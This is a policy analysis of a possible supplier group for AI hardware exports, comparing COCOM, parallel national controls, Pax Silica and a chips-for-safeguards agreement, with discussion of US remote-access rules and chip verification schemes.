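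Stockpiling distorts the market shares as well. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell $10 billion of equipment in a year when foreign companies sell $40 billion, much of it to factories buying early, so the local share is 20 per cent. If foreign sales fall to $25 billion the next year because those factories already have what they need, the local share rises to 29 per cent, even though Chinese toolmakers have not increased their sales or improved their technology. A rush to buy foreign equipment lowers the local share in the same way, so Chinese toolmakers probably did better in 2023 and 2024 than their market share suggests.

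A better test would compare restricted factories with similar ones that can still import freely. If the restricted factories switched to Chinese tools much faster, the controls were probably the cause, and if both groups switched at the same rate, the cause was probably subsidies and official orders. Chinese chipmakers don't publish the data needed for this comparison. The available figures support a delay of some years in China's most advanced chips and, with less certainty, a somewhat larger market for Chinese etching and deposition tools. The same controls could easily have caused both effects, because a factory that can't import EUV scanners or American etching tools can buy Chinese replacements only for the etching tools.

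## What could a supplier group for AI hardware look like?

Six governments have authority over most of the companies that make advanced AI hardware outside China: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Israel. They have no common control list and no committee that decides for them. The closest thing to a group is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership with a non-binding declaration that Taiwan hasn't signed. A stronger group could copy the committee that restricted Western trade with the Soviet bloc, or it could allow chip sales to any country that accepts checks on its AI development. The choice depends largely on whether its members want to stay ahead of China or to make AI development verifiable everywhere.

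### The choices that members face

A supplier group has to choose its members, the items it controls and a way of making decisions. It also needs terms for buyers in other countries, rules on what members tell each other, and some means of enforcement.

A larger group gives buyers fewer alternative suppliers, but its members find it harder to agree. Suppose each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, and one objection is enough to block it. A group of six would pass 53 per cent of proposals (0.9 to the power of 6), a group of 17 would pass 17 per cent, and a group of 25 would pass 7 per cent. Governments bargain in practice, so a large group would do better. It could also let only the governments that supply an item vote on the rules for it. The Netherlands would then keep a veto over scanner rules, but a member without a chip industry could not block them.

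The table applies these choices to four models. COCOM was the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. Parallel national controls are similar rules that governments adopt separately, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan began to do in 2023. Belfield proposed the Secure Chips Agreement in 2024, and nobody has negotiated it.

| | COCOM | Parallel national controls | Pax Silica | Secure Chips Agreement |
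|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 by the end: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia | Any suppliers that agree | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Countries that accept AI safeguards |
| Controlled items | Common lists of arms, nuclear and industrial goods | Similar national lists | None | The most advanced AI chips |
| Decisions | Unanimous | Each government alone | No rule | An international agency certifies buyers |
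| Terms for buyers | Exceptions for particular sales to communist countries | Each government's own licensing policy | None | Certified regulation of advanced AI |
| Information | Members saw each other's requests for exceptions | Private consultation | Working groups, so far only proposed | Chip registry and audits |
| Enforcement | National law | National law | None | No advanced chips without certification |

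### How many governments have to refuse?

The next table gives, for each item, the smallest set of governments that could deny it to a foreign buyer. This assumes that a government can control exports from its territory and the companies based there, and that the buyer has no good domestic source. The table leaves out American claims over foreign products.

| Item | Main suppliers | Smallest set of governments | Qualification |
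|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Netherlands | The United States or Germany could also stop production by withholding parts |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | A Chinese scanner that worked well in production would weaken the refusal |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Micron makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan |
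| Leading-edge logic chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Japan would join the set if Rapidus succeeded |
| Metrology and inspection tools | KLA, Applied Materials, Onto, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec, ASML, Nova, Camtek | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Israel | German and South Korean companies also make some of these tools |

The Netherlands can deny a buyer EUV scanners on its own, though it may want a group to share the blame. Denying immersion scanners takes two governments, and denying memory takes a different two. Metrology takes at least four because many companies make ordinary measuring tools, although Japan alone could deny a buyer Lasertec's EUV mask inspection machines. Members could therefore form small agreements on particular items instead of waiting for all six governments to agree on everything.

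The sets of countries would grow if a government could control only the factories on its own soil. Japan and Taiwan would then have to help control Micron's memory, and Ireland would have to help control chips from Intel's advanced factory there. The sets would shrink if every company obeyed the American foreign direct product rule, because the United States could then block nearly everything in the table by itself. A supplier group is partly an alternative to compelling foreign companies in this way.

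The table also covers only first sales. An EUV scanner weighs well over a hundred tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to install it, so a dealer could hardly resell one secretly. AI chips are easier to resell secretly because they fit in ordinary freight and work without their maker's help. A group that controlled chips would need help from customs officers and access to data-centre records in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which aren't in any of the sets.

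Taiwan is the hardest of the six to include. Its diplomatic status normally keeps it out of treaty organisations, and China would press the others to exclude it from anything similar. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and a group without a treaty could use similar wording. Taiwan could instead follow the group's list without joining, as it already does with the EU's, but it would then have no vote on rules for TSMC, and members might share less intelligence with it.

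Israel matters for only one row of the table, but a group of the other five would leave a gap in measuring equipment for packaging. Israel might also have to pass its draft export bill before its membership had much effect.

### A committee like COCOM

The United States and its Western European allies set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. It had no treaty and met in Paris, largely in secret. Its members restricted exports of the same goods, and a government that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country needed an exception, which any other member could block.

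This veto over individual sales is much stronger than the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, which let each member decide its own licences. It would also restrict the United States. Under COCOM's rule, the Netherlands could have blocked the American licences for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, which would have addressed the Dutch complaint that Washington restricts machine sales while allowing chip sales. An American administration would be unlikely to give a foreign government that power.

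COCOM worked as well as it did because its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on American money and protection. Under a 1951 law, the United States could cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, the members disagreed about China. In 1952 they adopted a stricter list for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted the trade and abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957. Other members soon did the same.

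Chip suppliers would find it harder to stay united than COCOM's members did, because the Soviet bloc bought only a few per cent of Western exports, whereas China is a major customer of all the largest toolmakers. The United States also no longer has the leverage that came from funding European and Japanese recovery. Even with a common list and a veto, COCOM failed to stop some important sales, including Toshiba Machine's.

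COCOM's dealings with outsiders are easier to copy. In the 1980s the United States offered neutral countries easier access to American technology if they adopted comparable controls. A chip group could offer Israel or Singapore the same terms without giving either a veto.

The members dissolved COCOM in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. A similar committee would probably control chip equipment more tightly than any of the other models, but only if the suppliers agreed about China far more than they do now.

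### Parallel national controls

Governments can avoid the veto by agreeing privately on what to control and then each changing its own law. The January 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment worked this way, and the EU uses a similar method among its 27 governments to bypass Wassenaar.

The United States also rewards countries that take part. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Under it, exporters don't need an individual licence to send certain new technologies, including quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, to countries that have adopted matching controls. Countries that stay out lose nothing they already had, whereas the MATCH Act would punish governments that missed a deadline.

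Parallel controls also suit Taiwan, which can copy a list without anyone having to decide whether it is a state. Such controls can start with the two or three governments that matter for an item, and others can join later.

Their weakness is that a government can approve a sale its partners would refuse, and the partners may not find out. The suppliers could fix part of this by copying the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on consulting about refused sales. They could also announce new rules on the day they take effect, so buyers have no time to stock up. Neither step requires a treaty, but both would require governments to share information about their companies' customers.

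In June 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington feared one of the company's top machines had ended up in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there. If the suppliers kept a shared register of each scanner's location and the engineers who last serviced it, they could settle such a question quickly.

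### What the Pax Silica signatories agreed to

The Pax Silica declaration of 12 December 2025 creates no legal duties. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), the governments "encourage", "seek" and "intend" to cooperate on everything from minerals to AI models. They name no controlled items and set no voting rule or penalty. They come closest to export control when they say they understand the importance of cooperating on enforcement of "our respective policies", which leaves each government free to decide its own policy.

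Seven governments signed that day: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Heidlage and Kolluru write that Israel attended without signing, but the Australian government's list includes Israel, as do later accounts. The Australian list is better evidence because Australia itself signed.

The Netherlands took part in the launch but didn't sign until 23 June 2026. The State Department counted it as the fifteenth country to sign, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Amerikaanse AI-alliantie*. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed during a visit to Washington in which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act. He could do both because signing didn't commit his government to anything on ASML. The European Commission announced the EU's signature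 two days later in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on opportunities from AI had 35, a number some reports confuse with the membership count. Five of the six governments in the membership table have now signed the declaration, and Taiwan has joined discussions as a guest. Many of the newer signatories, such as Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, supply none of the items in the table, so it would make little difference to a buyer if they refused to sell, though some could help with minerals or shipping.

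On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign a week later, but it is unclear whether they did.

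The new declaration, reproduced from the State Department's release in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), comes somewhat closer to a control list. It defines sensitive technologies to include the "means of production" for AI supply chains, along with parts, software and knowledge. That could cover an immersion scanner, a laser for one and an engineer's knowledge of how to repair it. The signatories also count "undue economic leverage" as a harm, so the definition extends well beyond weapons. But they didn't list any machines or promise to refuse any sale. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) covers a separate American rule announced at the same time.

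Participants in the Pax Silica Founders Retreat proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, use of AI, supply chains, secure hubs and AI security. None is mainly about export licences. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) says the participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, so there should be some evidence by mid-2027 of whether the groups are useful.

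Pax Silica has focused on investment and trade. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). One of its projects, Pax Pass, would speed approved shipments of AI goods through Panama after checking the cargo. The same checks could later help trace diverted chips, though this isn't the project's stated purpose. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* warns that without a clear division of roles the consortium could become "a forum that discusses everything and delivers little".

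Pax Silica has many of the right members for a supplier group but hardly any rules. It might still be a useful place to negotiate some. Three or four suppliers could draft a list in one of its working groups, and the others would not have to adopt it.

### The terms Washington set by itself

The United States has twice set terms for buyers worldwide on its own, without a supplier group. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put countries into three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 partner countries could buy AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would normally get none.

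All other countries were in the middle tier. Each had an allowance of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to around 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips with a TPP of about 15,800 each. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards the allowance. A government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies based in the top tier could apply for approval to build abroad if they kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

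The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS never enforced the rule, and its replacement took effect on 19 November 2026.

The new rule has no tiers or national allowances. It mainly targets remote access, which lets a Chinese company use an American chip in another country without importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies using remote access to get around existing restrictions. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and it also counts access by companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

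The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100s. The number is far smaller for newer chips. NVIDIA gives Rubin's speed as 35 to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, depending on the task. That implies a TPP of 140,000 to 200,000, so 60 to 86 Rubin GPUs, or roughly one rack of 72, would reach the limit.

The rule also applies after chips are delivered. According to The National Law Review (2026), a data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts selling this much access to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and Holland & Knight notes that they can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over linked sites. The rule covers customers from other countries too, if they train models for a Chinese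 company. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the operator files a report.

The US government now requires a licence for sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports its shipments each month. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only approved companies.

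BIS dated its announcement 15 November, the day Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Pax Silica evidently didn't give its members better terms for buying chips.

### Could a group adopt these terms?

Other suppliers could accept parts of the November rule fairly easily. They could require the same checks on data-centre customers and share the names of companies that fail them. BIS says it will consider how good a buyer country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. A group could turn these criteria into a published standard, so that Malaysia, for example, would know what it had to do to escape individual licensing.

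The exemption for American companies would cause more trouble. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a German or Japanese competitor can't. Other members would surely ask for the same exemption for their companies. The older rule was fairer in this respect, because it let companies from all top-tier countries apply for approval to build abroad.

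National allowances would be even harder to agree on. Members would have to divide chips among countries that some of them want as customers or allies, and they would reopen the argument with every new generation of chips. The suppliers also have different legal powers. The United States can attach conditions to the use of a chip because it claims authority over the chip wherever it goes. European export law mostly covers the transfer of goods, software and technology, and renting out time on a processor may not count as any of these. Taiwan and South Korea would probably need new laws too.

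A group could avoid much of this by concentrating on chipmaking equipment and leaving remote access to American law. American chips dominate the market, so America's partners would help less with controlling chips than with controlling lithography scanners. But they would have no say over remote-access terms that affect their own cloud companies.

### Chips in return for AI safeguards

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country's access to the most advanced chips would depend on how it regulates AI instead of on its relations with the United States. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safeguards and check that countries followed them. Countries could import these chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so that members also gained from joining.

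Certification would start at home. Governments would require companies to assess the risks before a very large training run, protect their systems from theft, report how large data centres are being used, and test models before release. Belfield expects this to involve only five to ten of the biggest companies. His plan for the chips has four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
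2. Owners record every transfer, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves.
4. The registry and audits support the agency's wider monitoring of AI development.

The first phase looks practical. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through a few packaging plants, which could record each chip before it is sold. The House committee expected American companies to produce and deploy 14 million chips at home in 2025, which is fewer than the new cars Americans register in a year.

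The later phases depend on governments that may not want to take part. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of a network of national AI safety institutes, whose founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan and Israel were not in that network, and the Netherlands belonged only through the EU. The governments that wrote the safeguards would therefore only partly overlap with those that could refuse to supply the hardware.

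The United States would also have to qualify. When Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Helberg's remarks about restriction suggest little interest in replacing it with rules an international agency could certify. The suppliers could exempt the United States, but other countries could then reasonably ask why they had to accept inspections.

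Denying a country chips would not deal with every danger, because it could still steal a trained model and run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the RAND research institute. He also concedes that the plan would make less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important.

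The agreement is the most attractive of the four models for countries outside the alliance because buyers could earn access to chips. It is probably also the slowest to negotiate. Belfield says such institutions may take years or decades to build.

### Staying ahead of China or checking everyone

A group that wants to keep its members ahead of China should control what China needs most, above all lithography scanners, their parts and servicing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The group can be small, but it has to exclude China. Members can keep their lists and intelligence secret. They also need to raise the limits on chips as technology improves, because only their lead over China matters. They have little reason to worry about how a friendly country uses its chips unless it passes them on.

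A group that wants to verify AI development has to know where chips are in every country, including the United States. It has to track older chips too, since a large number of them can still train a dangerous model. The group needs China as a member, because China develops advanced AI and makes some of its own chips. Inspectors have to share enough information for rivals to trust the results.

These aims can conflict. Selling China inspected H200s might help verification by giving Chinese developers another reason to accept monitoring, but it would also reduce the American lead. Refusing to sell them protects the lead but encourages China to build a supply chain that no foreign government can monitor.

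Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put verification first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under their proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of a council governing the agreement, and as many other countries as possible would then be brought in. Inspectors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them, to stop anyone diverting them to a secret data centre. Members would also control exports of chips and the inputs for making them.

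Older chips are harder to find, since millions have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues would look for them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections. Under their proposal, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until manufacturers could build reliable monitoring into the hardware.

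The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. In 2024, governments had begun to use a threshold of 10²⁶ for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the ban's limit.

By a rough calculation, these limits are much stricter than those in the November rule. Suppose H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. The 750 chips that the American rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese customers without a licence could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days but would need almost 11 years to reach 10²⁶. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach even 10²⁴. The American limit is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a leading model at one site, but far too high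 for an agreement meant to catch every run that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous.

Supply records could also support less drastic agreements. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit for auditors to send a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might fail to answer in time. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing. The method works only if the auditor has a complete registry of chips.

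Concentrated supply helps most with chips made by TSMC, Samsung and Intel, but little with Huawei's processors, which come from Chinese factories. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC, which China would have to grant. The more chips China makes for itself, the less foreign suppliers can contribute to verification. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare an agreement before the supply chain spreads out, though they accept that the political will for one doesn't yet exist.

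American and Chinese officials have so far discussed much smaller steps than letting inspectors count chips. In September they talked about an emergency system for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but it was not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The aims may need separate institutions. A few suppliers could control equipment, while a wider body that included China kept the chip registry and ran inspections. China might refuse to join the wider body while the equipment controls targeted it. It might join if membership brought some relief from them, but then the suppliers would have to give up part of their lead.

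### Rank, exclusion and cost

Any group that sets terms for others creates a hierarchy. The AI Diffusion Rule put only 10 of the EU's 27 members in its top tier, which split the single market. Even favoured partners worry about depending on the countries at the top. In December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and she called for investment where Europe's dependence was most dangerous (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

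Supporters of a conditional system can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, yet nearly every country has joined it. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got access to civil nuclear technology and some protection from their neighbours' nuclear ambitions. A chip group would need to offer a comparable benefit and publish conditions that any country could meet. Belfield's proposal does this better than the American rules do, though the suppliers would still decide which countries had chips to share.

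A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said after the San Francisco signing that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reports. The State Department has said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country, which is more plausible for its investment projects than for a future control list. Suppliers that regard China as a military threat can reasonably reply that no group would give its main target a vote. That justifies excluding China from a group that controls equipment, but not from an agreement to limit dangerous AI development, which would achieve little without one of the two leading developers.

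Other countries may refuse to choose between Pax Silica and a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI. Singapore and Kazakhstan have joined both, and a supplier group that forced them to leave one might lose their help in tracing chips.

Refusing to sell would also cost some members more than others. A ban on immersion scanners would hurt ASML most, while every member would share the gain in security. The US government argues that American toolmakers have already given up sales and that US protection is worth a great deal to its allies.

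Members could share the cost by paying affected companies, ordering more from them or restricting chips and machines together. Existing funds are far too small to compensate the companies. The United States has planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica investment consortium, mainly for energy and minerals. ASML alone sold about €9.5 billion worth of machines and services to China in 2025, roughly forty times as much. A rule that covered H200s as well as scanners would cost the American treasury nothing, but NVIDIA would have to give up its remaining hopes of selling the chip in China.
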